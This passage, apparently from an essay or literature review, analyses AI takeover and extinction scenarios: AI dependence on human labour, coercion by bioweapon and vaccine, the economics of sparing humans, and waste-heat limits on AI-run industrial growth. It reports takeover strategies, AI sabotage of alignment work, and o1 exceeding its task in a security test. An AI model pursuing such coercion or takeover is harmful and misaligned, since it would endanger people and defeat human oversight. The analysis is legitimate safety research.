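As long as an AI needs human workers, they could in principle stop it by refusing to work. If they could do that in practice, the AI wouldn't have completed its takeover, because humans could still overrule it. Cotra nevertheless thinks an AI might keep firm control of the world while depending on people for important physical tasks. It would have to make sure they kept working.

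In AI 2027, the AI gets people's cooperation without force. The pay is excellent, most diseases are curable, and trust in the AI grows with every week that nothing bad happens. People have enormous bargaining power in 2028 but don't know they need to use it. By 2029, everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, and hardly anyone's work matters.

AI Impacts thinks an AI's preparations would expose it, since people would notice it practising chip manufacturing or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice that it had the wrong goals. Cotra likewise suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency as a sign that an AI is trying to take over. Watching for these steps could expose an AI that was secretly building its own industry, but it wouldn't help much if companies and governments were deliberately automating the same industries, as Cotra expects. In AI 2027, the robot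 factories operate openly and governments keep approving more.

People might also use the time to build defences. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario lets only one side benefit from superhuman technology. He argues that if humans benefited too, the scenario's biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them.

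In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or small companies might manage it with a weaker AI in 2028, but he thinks that would be too little, too late, and that Agent-5 might sabotage their work with regulation and distractions. Lifland added that it may matter more whether people can tell by then if an AI is aligned. If they could, they might still discover a reason to stop building robots for it. Buterin's defences would be much less useful if the AI that designed them was secretly working against humans.

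An AI that couldn't win people's trust might threaten them instead. In the interview, Lifland described another scenario in which an AI releases a bioweapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. That AI kills many people while it still needs human labour, and the survivors work for it because they need the vaccine. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI in control could also order one part of the population to kill another. AI Impacts is more sceptical about coercion, because the AI would need skilled people in many countries to cooperate, which is harder to achieve than getting cooperation from a small group it had picked itself.

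### Keeping only the workers it needs

An AI's dependence on human labour gives it no reason to spare people whose labour it doesn't need. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Forty million people would be half a percent of humanity. A patient AI might therefore keep the engineers, miners and electricians alive and kill everyone else long before it became self-sufficient.

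Cotra asked Lee whether an AI could get by with a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions exactly. Lee thinks AI could run a society in roughly this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but it would need tens of millions of willing people because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that machines couldn't. If a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could instead use bad robots and constantly repair or replace them. On this view, an AI would almost always need either many people or none.

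Cotra thinks an AI could more plausibly rely on coerced workers or willing defectors once it needed only thousands or hundreds of people. Guarding a few hundred people would be far easier than preventing strikes by tens of millions in dozens of countries. Human bargaining power would therefore shrink as automation advanced, well before the AI could manage without people.

Killing everyone else early would still cause problems for the AI. The workers need food, medicine and many other goods that people outside the AI industry produce. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that chips and energy could be separated from the rest of the economy. The remaining workers would also see what to expect once they were no longer useful. An AI that felt secure could avoid these problems by leaving everyone alive for a few more years while it built robots. An AI that felt insecure might accept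 them to prevent resistance.

Even then, humanity wouldn't be extinct while the workers lived, and they might have children. Extinction might come decades after the first killings, once robots could take over the last human jobs and the AI had some reason to kill the people who did them.

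## Industrial expansion and the cost of sparing humans

Once robots can do all the work, an AI no longer needs people, and they could die out even if it doesn't want them dead. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt argues that if an AI held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, they would die, probably as a by-product of its industrial expansion. How soon they died would depend on how fast that industry grew, but they might survive if the AI were willing to give up enough to leave them somewhere to live.

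### What a growing industry would do to Earth

The AI could take the land that people farm, or change the climate until nothing grows there. It could also burn living things for energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the whole biosphere would give the AI a one-time gain of roughly ten days of sunlight. Soares thinks even that could be worth having, because an earlier start would let the AI's probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

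Christiano replied that this gain is negligible compared with the time an AI would save by ignoring pollution. He also thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more plausible cause of death than Soares's energy collectors around the sun. Pollution would start with the first factories, long before an AI built the collectors.

Greenhouse gases would probably cause the early damage. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the extra warming from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, and the heat that human energy use releases directly at about 0.04 watts. An AI that burned coal and gas would therefore ruin the climate long before direct heat from its machines did. It could avoid this by switching to clean energy, but it would produce waste heat whatever energy source it used.

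### The heat limit

Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Do the Math, a blog about energy and growth, explains that Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls this constraint on the growth of AI data centres the "Kelvin Limit".

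Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, which gives Balbi and Lingam a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). Q is the heat that industry adds, and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet and over day and night, and Earth reflects 30% of it. Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives similar figures of 23 terawatts for human heat and 120,000 terawatts for sunlight. Heat from human energy use is therefore about one part in 6,000 of absorbed sunlight, and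 warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree.

By this formula, warming of 10 degrees would take about 15% more heat, or 17% if the greenhouse effect is treated as a fixed 33 degrees. The midpoint, 16%, is about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 940 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would pass that level after ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Balbi and Lingam cite research in which rapid warming of about 6 degrees could cause global biodiversity to collapse, and warming of 10 to 12 degrees would make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. Even that wouldn't kill everyone, because people could still live near the poles. At around 42 degrees of warming, Earth would start losing its water to space. Warming would have to double about three times to go from 6 degrees to 42, so if growth continued, the polar refuges wouldn't last long.

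Most of the warming would come at the end. The formula gives 1.5 degrees after seven doublings, 3 after eight, 6 after nine and almost 12 after ten. People who looked only at the temperature might see little reason to worry until the AI's industry was a few doublings from making their countries uninhabitable.

The formula gives the temperature Earth would eventually reach. The oceans take years to warm, so the actual temperature would lag if industry grew very fast. However, the formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and beyond some point the warming could continue by itself until the surface was about as hot as boiling water. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that this runaway greenhouse begins at 10% more sunlight in some climate models and at more than 21% in others. If waste heat acts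 like sunlight, as the paper assumes, the 16% that gives 10 degrees of warming in the simple formula might already be enough to end human life on Earth.

Better technology would delay the date only a little. If the AI's machines released a tenth as much heat for the same work, its economy could double just over three more times. Blocking all sunlight would also allow about three more doublings, but would leave people without crops. Abbot and Malani are fairly optimistic about a human economy, because output per unit of energy has been rising by about 1.2% a year, which could support modest growth with no increase in energy use. At that rate, efficiency takes 58 years to double, which is far too slow to help if the economy doubles every year or two.

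All of this assumes that the AI adds energy to the sunlight Earth already absorbs, as fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar power beamed down from space do. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed Earth anyway, so they add heat only by being darker than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's idealised case, perfectly black panels add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collect. By the same formula, covering all of Earth's land with such panels would warm the planet by less than 10 degrees. But that would leave no farmland, so if an AI ran on ground-based solar power, people would starve before the heat killed them.

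### How fast an AI-run industry could grow

The best recent estimate of how fast industry could grow with robot workers comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding. Today's economy can't do this, because new factories would have no one to work in them. If factories could make robots to work in them, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods.

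Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. An AI that didn't care about the climate would have less reason to accept this slower rate. Growth would start slowly either way, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If it then doubled every year, the tenth doubling would come after 14 years rather than ten.

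The table shows how long constant growth in added energy would take to produce 10 and 42 degrees of warming. The figures leave out the slow start, the lag in the oceans and all feedbacks.

| Growth in energy use | Time to 10 degrees | Time to 42 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 10 months | 1 year |
| Doubles every year | 10 years | 12 years |
| Doubles every two years | 20 years | 24 years |
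| 30% a year | 26 years | 32 years |
| 2% a year | about 350 years | about 425 years |

The growth rate in the 2% row is close to the average for human energy use since the industrial revolution. The row's result agrees with an older estimate, cited by Balbi and Lingam, of about 10 degrees in 350 years if energy trends continue. Growth of 30% is the upper end of what Growiec and Prettner suggest for an economy run by AI, if energy use rises as fast as output.

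Monthly doubling is the most speculative scenario in the table, but Binder has looked for a physical reason to rule it out. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* examines energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. Today's solar panels take about a year. However, most of their mass is there to help them survive decades of weather, and in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel would only have to last until it was replaced.

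Binder therefore designed a minimal system of thin solar panels, batteries and power lines, all built to last one year. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to build. Allowing for the factories that build it and for transport delays, he estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The rest of the economy might also not grow as fast, since robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than panels.

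Panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts in this design, compared with the 18 that humanity uses by Binder's count. That is between eight and nine doublings. If the AI's economy doubled every two years, panels would cover all the land after about 17 years, and only half of it two years earlier. If it doubled every month, this would take about eight and a half months. Most of the metals would last until the land was covered, but tin would run short earlier, and copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land.

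Greenblatt mentions that an AI might not care about growth or might dislike change, but he doesn't think this would help people much, because its other activities could still kill them. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that companies are unlikely to build such an AI, or to stop there if they do. They train AI to solve harder and harder problems, and he thinks this makes it more tenacious. In one security test, for example, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, to save itself work.

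### What it would cost to leave people alive

An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to build its industry more cleanly, more slowly or somewhere else. Abbot and Malani note that the heat limit on Earth disappears if power generation and industry move into space. The AI would lose some time by moving before it had made full use of Earth. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses a month rather than a year, and adds that people who expect an AI to develop much faster than he does should expect a delay of only hours or days.

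A project that lasts a billion years loses about one part in 12 billion if it starts a month late. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach.

An AI that has already moved into space would also give up little by leaving Earth in place. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power collected throughout the solar system could be about a billion times what panels on Earth could collect. Yudkowsky calculates that a shell of collectors around the sun would lose one part in 2.2 billion of its energy if the AI left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The loss would be a much smaller share of the AI's total energy if it could also reach other stars.

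An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth as it is. Greenblatt says that an AI with only a very slight motive to spare people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running digital copies would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total or less. By Yudkowsky's figures, eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take more.

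These savings let an AI use fewer resources on humans without killing everyone. If an AI wanted humans to exist but didn't care how many, it could put ten thousand people in a shelter and let the rest die. An AI that kept only digital copies of people would still have caused biological extinction.

### Whether a very slight motive would be enough

If sparing people takes so few resources, an AI might do it for a very weak reason. Christiano argues that humans act on such reasons all the time. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more to protect the environment, avoid killing strangers, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts that an AI's preferences will be any tidier than ours, because they will come out of a messy training process. There are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that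 created it, and an AI with more separate desires is more likely to have one that concerns people.

A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without being fond of humans in particular. It would never create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming existing ones. If another species had built the AI, it would respect that species in the same way.

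Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only "a very tiny fraction" to spare people, according to the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless. But like Soares, he thinks getting an AI to care even that much is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He compares it to having a computer that normally runs an old operating system run Windows 11 very occasionally, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

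The comparison is convincing if caring about people is like a long program that someone has to write deliberately. Christiano expects AIs to develop it by accident, much as humans presumably came to care about endangered frogs without being designed to. The disagreement is about how likely such an accident is to produce a form of caring that protects actual people.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very unlikely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, they suppose that an AI ends up with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Its other preferences would also interfere.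 An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still edit them, just as people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

Most of these examples are reasons to doubt that the future would be good, not that humans would survive. People who live forever under the values of the 2020s are not extinct. The granted wish does end in extinction, but it would be delayed until somebody made the wish. Heavy editing might count as extinction, but only under a broad definition like Greenblatt's.

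In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky argues against a weaker claim, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares sparing Earth's sunlight to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77. Arnault had $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, and $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the fraction of the sun's output that reaches Earth. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to anyone who asks, but that doesn't give him a reason to, and he won't. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he was bankrupt, he could pay for only about two billion things, far fewer than the number he might pay for.

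Christiano could accept all of this, because he doesn't claim that an AI would spend its resources at random. People made the AI, filled its training data and were the main obstacle in its way, so its preferences are more likely to involve them than some arbitrary object. Yudkowsky writes that the Arnault example depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to", which leaves open how likely an AI is to want to spare people.

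People couldn't necessarily pay for the sunlight either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky objects that the law assumes that both countries exist. It doesn't guarantee that people could use Earth's sunlight to make anything an AI values more than what the AI could make from the same sunlight. That sunlight provides nearly 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses today, and the AI would probably have a use for it.

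The absolute amount an AI would give up by sparing humans matters more for some motives than for others. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that assigns a value of 1,000 to each star it can use and −1 to each person it kills. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. Suppose it could eventually reach 10²⁰ stars, and would lose a billionth of them by delaying to spare people. That is 100 billion stars, far more than eight million, so the AI would kill everyone, even though it assigns negative value to killing them and would give up only a tiny share of the stars by sparing them.

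If an AI set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, a billionth or more would be enough to spare them, however many stars there were. Humans often treat small causes this way, because another dollar spent on themselves matters less to them as they get richer. An AI might not if its main goal could always make use of another star. Predicting whether an AI would spare people therefore requires knowing something about how it weighs its preferences against each other, even if sparing them would take few resources.

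### Trade with aliens and with distant strangers

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else would pay for it. Greenblatt includes aliens among the possible buyers. If the AI expects to meet other civilisations that value living humans as it spreads through space, it might keep a few people to sell. Soares grants that an AI could plausibly store people's brain states and sell those to aliens. Nobody would need to stay alive in the meantime, so the prospect of a sale is a better reason to keep records of people than to keep them alive. An AI could store the records and still cause biological extinction immediately.

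A stranger reason an AI might spare humans is acausal trade, which means cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other. Suppose that a civilisation beyond the range of any signal built a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and they want creatures in the position they were once in to survive elsewhere. They can work out what AIs like the one ruling Earth tend to want, and spend a little of their wealth on it. The AI on Earth can work out that such civilisations probably exist and would reward only AIs that spare their creators. If both sides predict each other well enough, both can gain without either proposing a deal.

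The other party might also be human. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics the world has many branches, and in some of them people may have kept control of their AI. Christiano suggests that these people could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people. This could work even on an AI that rejected the more abstract reasoning behind acausal trade.

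Soares considers one version of these arguments "mumbojumbo". The commenter on Greenblatt's notes has more specific doubts. If humans lost control in nearly every branch, the few survivors would have very little to offer. Aliens would also have to be kind in an unusual way, minding the loss of existing humans even if a trillion happy new beings replaced them. Greenblatt agrees that most potential trading partners might have better uses for their resources, but replies that a small fraction of them could still be enough because sparing humans takes so few resources. The AI would also have to care about such deals, which he doesn't take for granted.

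Timing may be the biggest problem. A commenter on Soares's post thinks an AI might take these considerations seriously only when it is too late. An AI that doubled its industry every year would have about a decade to work out what distant strangers might want before heat from that industry killed the people they wanted to save. If it was unsure, it would give up little by waiting or keeping some people in a shelter, but it would have to think of doing so.

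### When a slight motive fails

Greenblatt thinks an AI is more likely than not to have some slight motive to spare people, but he describes three situations in which this might not save them.

An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. The loss from a month's delay is tiny only if the AI values the distant future almost as much as the present. With the discount rate ρ from Growiec and Prettner's equation, postponing everything by a month loses the AI a share of 1 − e^(−ρ/12) of the total value. At 5% a year, an unremarkable rate in an economic model, that is about 0.4%, or four million times Greenblatt's billionth. To lose no more than one part in a million, the AI would have to discount the future by at most about 0.001% a year.

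Impatience also makes Earth more valuable to an AI relative to everything else. At a discount rate of 5% a year, all production more than a century in the future accounts for less than 1% of what the AI cares about, so distant galaxies hardly count. It can use Earth's land and materials now. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from ruling the universe for billions of years, especially if the takeover itself is slow, and it should be more willing to accept a deal from humans today. But if it did take over, it would probably use up people's habitat as soon as it could.

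A race between AIs has a similar effect even if the AIs aren't impatient and the race never turns into the kind of war that Christiano worries about. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industry every year and will eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one of them delays its expansion by a month to protect Earth, its share drops from 50% to about 48.6%. That loss is more than ten million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate.

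The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, so Greenblatt treats races as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate, and it is hard to know whether they could. Binder, writing about governments, doubts that anyone could hold back an industrial explosion by agreement. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and a country two years ahead of its rival would have four times the output. Superintelligent AIs might be better than governments at checking whether a rival was keeping an agreement. But they might also divide up the universe and, as a commenter on Soares's post imagines, forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

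The last situation is neglect, in which an AI knows it has a slight preference for keeping people alive but never gets around to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities because it takes effort to notice them, keep track of them and give somebody the job. The owners of a building company might gladly pay a few dollars to save a rare beetle, but still pour concrete over it because nobody checked whether it was there. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect by an AI possible but unlikely. An AI planning the industry of a whole planet could probably spare some attention for the eight billion people living there.

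A stronger motive would make most of these failures less likely. Greenblatt thinks that an AI willing to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to people would probably keep them alive despite such problems. A very impatient AI might still not do so. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an AI that delays for a month loses about four thousandths of the value of its resources, so one willing to give up only one thousandth could wait about a week. It would have to move people into shelters quickly, or find some other way to keep them alive while its factories went on growing.

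## Background extinction risk under an AI that does not manage it

People could still die out under an AI that left them enough land, air and sunlight to live on, because asteroids, epidemics and industrial accidents can kill without anyone wanting them to. Governments try to prevent some of these disasters today, but after a takeover only the AI could do so on a large scale. It might not, and human survival would then depend on luck.

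Even a tiny constant annual hazard m eventually leads to extinction, after 1/m years on average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years. Humanity would then survive for 100 million years on average, but its chance of lasting a billion years would be about 1 in 22,000.

### How long people would last at today's risk

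Natural disasters pose little risk of human extinction on a scale of centuries. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate the risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier species such as *Homo erectus*, goes back about two million years, and the same reasoning gives a likely ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think their bounds are unlikely to be affected by the bias that arises because only a species that survived can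 look back on its record.

This method is almost useless for human-made dangers because the record is too short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even at a hazard of nearly 3% a year, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving them until now, so the record rules out only a very high risk. Estimates therefore rest on judgement. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk over roughly the next century at one in six, and Growiec and Prettner attribute about ten percentage points of that to AI. Just under seven points remain for everything else, mostly human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes some outcomes that people survive, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 0.1% a year for today's hazard, an often-cited number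 from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change.

The table turns these estimates into lifespans, on the assumption that the hazard never changes.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Expected lifespan | Chance of extinction within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, likely ceiling from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 0.03% |
| Natural, likely ceiling from *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 years | 0.3% |
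| Natural, almost certain ceiling | 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 years | 2% |
| Ord's estimate without AI | 1 in 1,450 | 1,450 years | 19% |
| Stern's figure | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 26% |

The first three rows give upper bounds on the hazard, so their lifespans are minimums. If a takeover left all these risks as they are, people would probably survive for the 300 years in which Greenblatt would count extinction as delayed. The eventual cause of extinction would almost certainly be something people had made.

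Growiec and Prettner reach similar figures. They think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. They expect transformative AI to cut it to decades unless someone can guarantee that the AI is aligned and corrigible. But the last figure includes the risk that the AI itself kills people, so it isn't an estimate of background risk.

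### Which disasters an AI would prevent

A takeover would probably change the hazard, but Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know whether it would raise or lower it. An AI could design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament and help people settle other planets. It could also design deadly pathogens or make nuclear war more likely. The effect depends largely on whether the AI protects people or only its own property.

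An AI that can overrule every government can also disarm them, and it would have reason to, since a nuclear war would wreck its power lines and chip factories. Even an AI that did not care about people might therefore make them safer than they are now. If it removed every human-made risk, left the natural ones alone and added none of its own, humanity could expect to survive for tens of thousands of years or more.

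Epidemics are different, because a virus that kills people doesn't damage machines. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them healthy until robots took over the last human jobs. A volcanic eruption that darkened the sky for several years could also starve people while an AI with nuclear power carried on much as before.

An asteroid big enough to end farming would also threaten factories, so an AI whose industry was on Earth would probably deflect it. The AI might not do so once most of its industry was in space. Space mining could even make an impact more likely. As Harris reports in *Summary* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad, drawing on Ord, points out that people would probably also use asteroid-deflection technology for mining and military operations, which may well increase the risk. An AI that mined asteroids would constantly move large rocks, and it would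 take care to keep them from hitting Earth only if it valued something there.

Readers of Harris's summary argued in the comments about how far an AI could reduce such risks if it tried. One expected an aligned AI to lower them permanently, and another called it wishful thinking to expect them to stay close to zero forever. Wei Dai thought that a civilisation that had invented nearly everything worth inventing could build defences against all known threats and would no longer have to worry about surprises from new technology. The risk would stay at 10% a century only if some threat were impossible or too expensive to defend against, and Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

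These commenters had in mind a civilisation that was trying to protect people. An AI that protected only machines might invent just as much and still leave people exposed. For example, it could put its data centres deep underground with their own power supply and be ready for almost any disaster on the surface.

Settling other planets might not help people either. According to Harris, Thorstad accepts that it would reduce some risks but doubts it would do much against bioterrorism or misaligned AI. After a takeover, people would also need the AI's permission to leave, and probably its spacecraft.

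### One shelter or several

People are hard to wipe out today partly because they are widely dispersed. *Extinction of the human species* adds that they can learn about a threat and respond to it. If an AI moved the people it spared into a single shelter, they would all live in one environment and could respond to a threat only with what the AI had given them.

Suppose a shelter has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic, fire or equipment failure that kills everyone inside. A population in a single shelter would last 1,000 years on average. A second shelter with the same risk would raise this to only 1,500 years if nobody resettled the first one to fail. But if the AI resettled an empty shelter from the other within about ten years, humanity would last around 50,000 years on average, because it would die out only if the second shelter failed before the first was resettled.

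A spare shelter would use a tiny share of the AI's resources. It would protect people much less if both shelters had the same design fault or depended on the same power plant. The AI would still have to notice when one was empty, so Greenblatt's worry about an AI that never gets around to acting on a slight preference applies for as long as people live in shelters, not only at the start.

### Risk that grows with the economy

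A constant hazard poorly describes a world whose economy doubles every few years. Growiec and Prettner's fourth failure mode, "mounting side effects of growth", is the unnoticed build-up of risk under AI rule. They argue that even a superhuman AI can't predict all the consequences of its actions, especially if it changes Earth's environment deeply. Its growing economy makes a war or a bioweapon attack more likely, and may also fill the air and water with pollutants. Other side effects could include waste heat and the erosion of people's social ties and sense of purpose.

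Growiec and Prettner start from a formula that Aschenbrenner and Trammell had proposed for an economy that people still run:

m(t) = m̃ C(t)^ε H(t)^(−β)

C is consumption and H is the amount of "safety goods", which could include systems for detecting new diseases. The constant m̃ sets the overall level of the hazard, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the hazard, but doubling safety goods too returns it to its original level.

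Growth doesn't have to end in disaster under this formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the hazard can rise at first and then fall, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and later falls as a country develops. A poor society gains a lot from a little more consumption, so it accepts dangerous technologies that make it richer. In a rich society, extra consumption matters less and people have a more valuable future to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety.

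*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds some evidence that societies behave like this. Health's share of spending has risen dramatically, and so has research spending on alternative energy. But hardly any money goes specifically to preventing human extinction. Ord estimated the worldwide total at about $100 million for 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure probably far understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters.

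A simulation of the curve starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The economy's productive capacity and the hazard both grow by 2% a year, and the hazard has now reached about 0.1%. It peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049, because society begins to pay for safety, and then declines permanently. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today.

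Surviving forever is possible because the hazard falls so fast that its sum over all future years is finite. In a simpler case, where the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, the sum is 0.72 and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−0.72), or 49%. If the hazard declines only in proportion to 1/t, its sum grows without limit and extinction is certain.

### Why an AI might not pay for safety

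Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI may underestimate the danger a growing economy poses to people, and spend nothing on safety, if it has locked in goals it was given before anyone realised the danger. They drop H from the formula, which leaves m(t) = m̃ C(t)^ε. The hazard then rises for as long as the economy grows, so the chance of long-run survival is zero. They expect a corrigible AI to follow the Kuznets curve instead.

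Without safety spending, extinction would be much more likely in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If the annual hazard rose in proportion to the economy from today's 0.1%, the chance that humanity had died out would pass 50% after about 135 years. If the economy grew by 30% a year, as it might under an AI, this would take 18 years.

Locked-in values aren't enough to produce this outcome, though, because an AI with fixed goals can still learn new facts. If it wants people to keep consuming for centuries, it has a reason to keep them alive and should start putting resources into safety once it discovers the danger. Failure mode 4 therefore needs a further condition, such as the AI continuing to misjudge the risk, a possibility that Growiec and Prettner mention, or having a goal it can pursue without any living people. For example, an AI that wanted to deliver as many goods as possible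 to human homes might keep delivering them after the residents had died.

An AI that understood the danger perfectly might also accept it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, which they measure with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so a rich society eventually prefers safety to more consumption. If γ is 1 or less, there is no such limit, and the ruler never spends enough on safety to prevent extinction altogether. With γ at 0.5 and the rest of the simulation unchanged, the hazard would settle at 0.5% a year even under the ruler's own best policy, and humanity could then expect to last another 200 years. An AI that always valued having more resources might make the same kind of choice.

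### The expected lifespan when risk mounts

For their calculations, Growiec and Prettner switch to a formula in which the hazard rises much more slowly:

m(t) = ε log C(t)

They measure consumption in multiples of what people need to survive, so C = 1 means bare subsistence. If consumption starts there and grows at a constant rate g, then C(t) = e^(gt) and log C(t) is simply gt. The hazard therefore rises by the same amount every year:

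m(t) = εgt

The survival probability depends on the sum of the hazard up to year t, which is εgt²/2:

M(t) = exp(−εgt²/2)

The expected lifespan is the area under this curve. The area under exp(−at²) from zero to infinity is ½√(π/a), and here a is εg/2, so

ET = √(π / (2εg))

Growth shortens the lifespan, but only through a square root. An economy that grows four times as fast halves it.

The table uses ε = 0.00087, a value from Growiec and Prettner's own results.

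| Growth rate | Hazard in year 50 | M(50) | M(100) | M(150) | M(300) | ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.3% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 78 years |
| 2% a year | 0.09% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 300 years |

At 30% growth, most of the risk comes several decades after the takeover. Humanity has almost a 99% chance of surviving the first ten years, compared with 88% under a constant hazard with the same expected lifespan. A safe first decade would therefore be little reason to think that the AI was managing the risk well.

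Average consumption would presumably be above subsistence at the time of a takeover, and a richer world starts at a higher level of risk. If people initially consume ten times what they need to survive, humanity's expected lifespan drops from 78 to 70 years at 30% annual growth and from 300 to about 213 years at 2%. The drop is larger at 2% because an economy takes 115 years to grow tenfold at that rate, so starting richer skips 115 years of low risk, compared with less than eight years at 30%.

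### How far to trust these numbers

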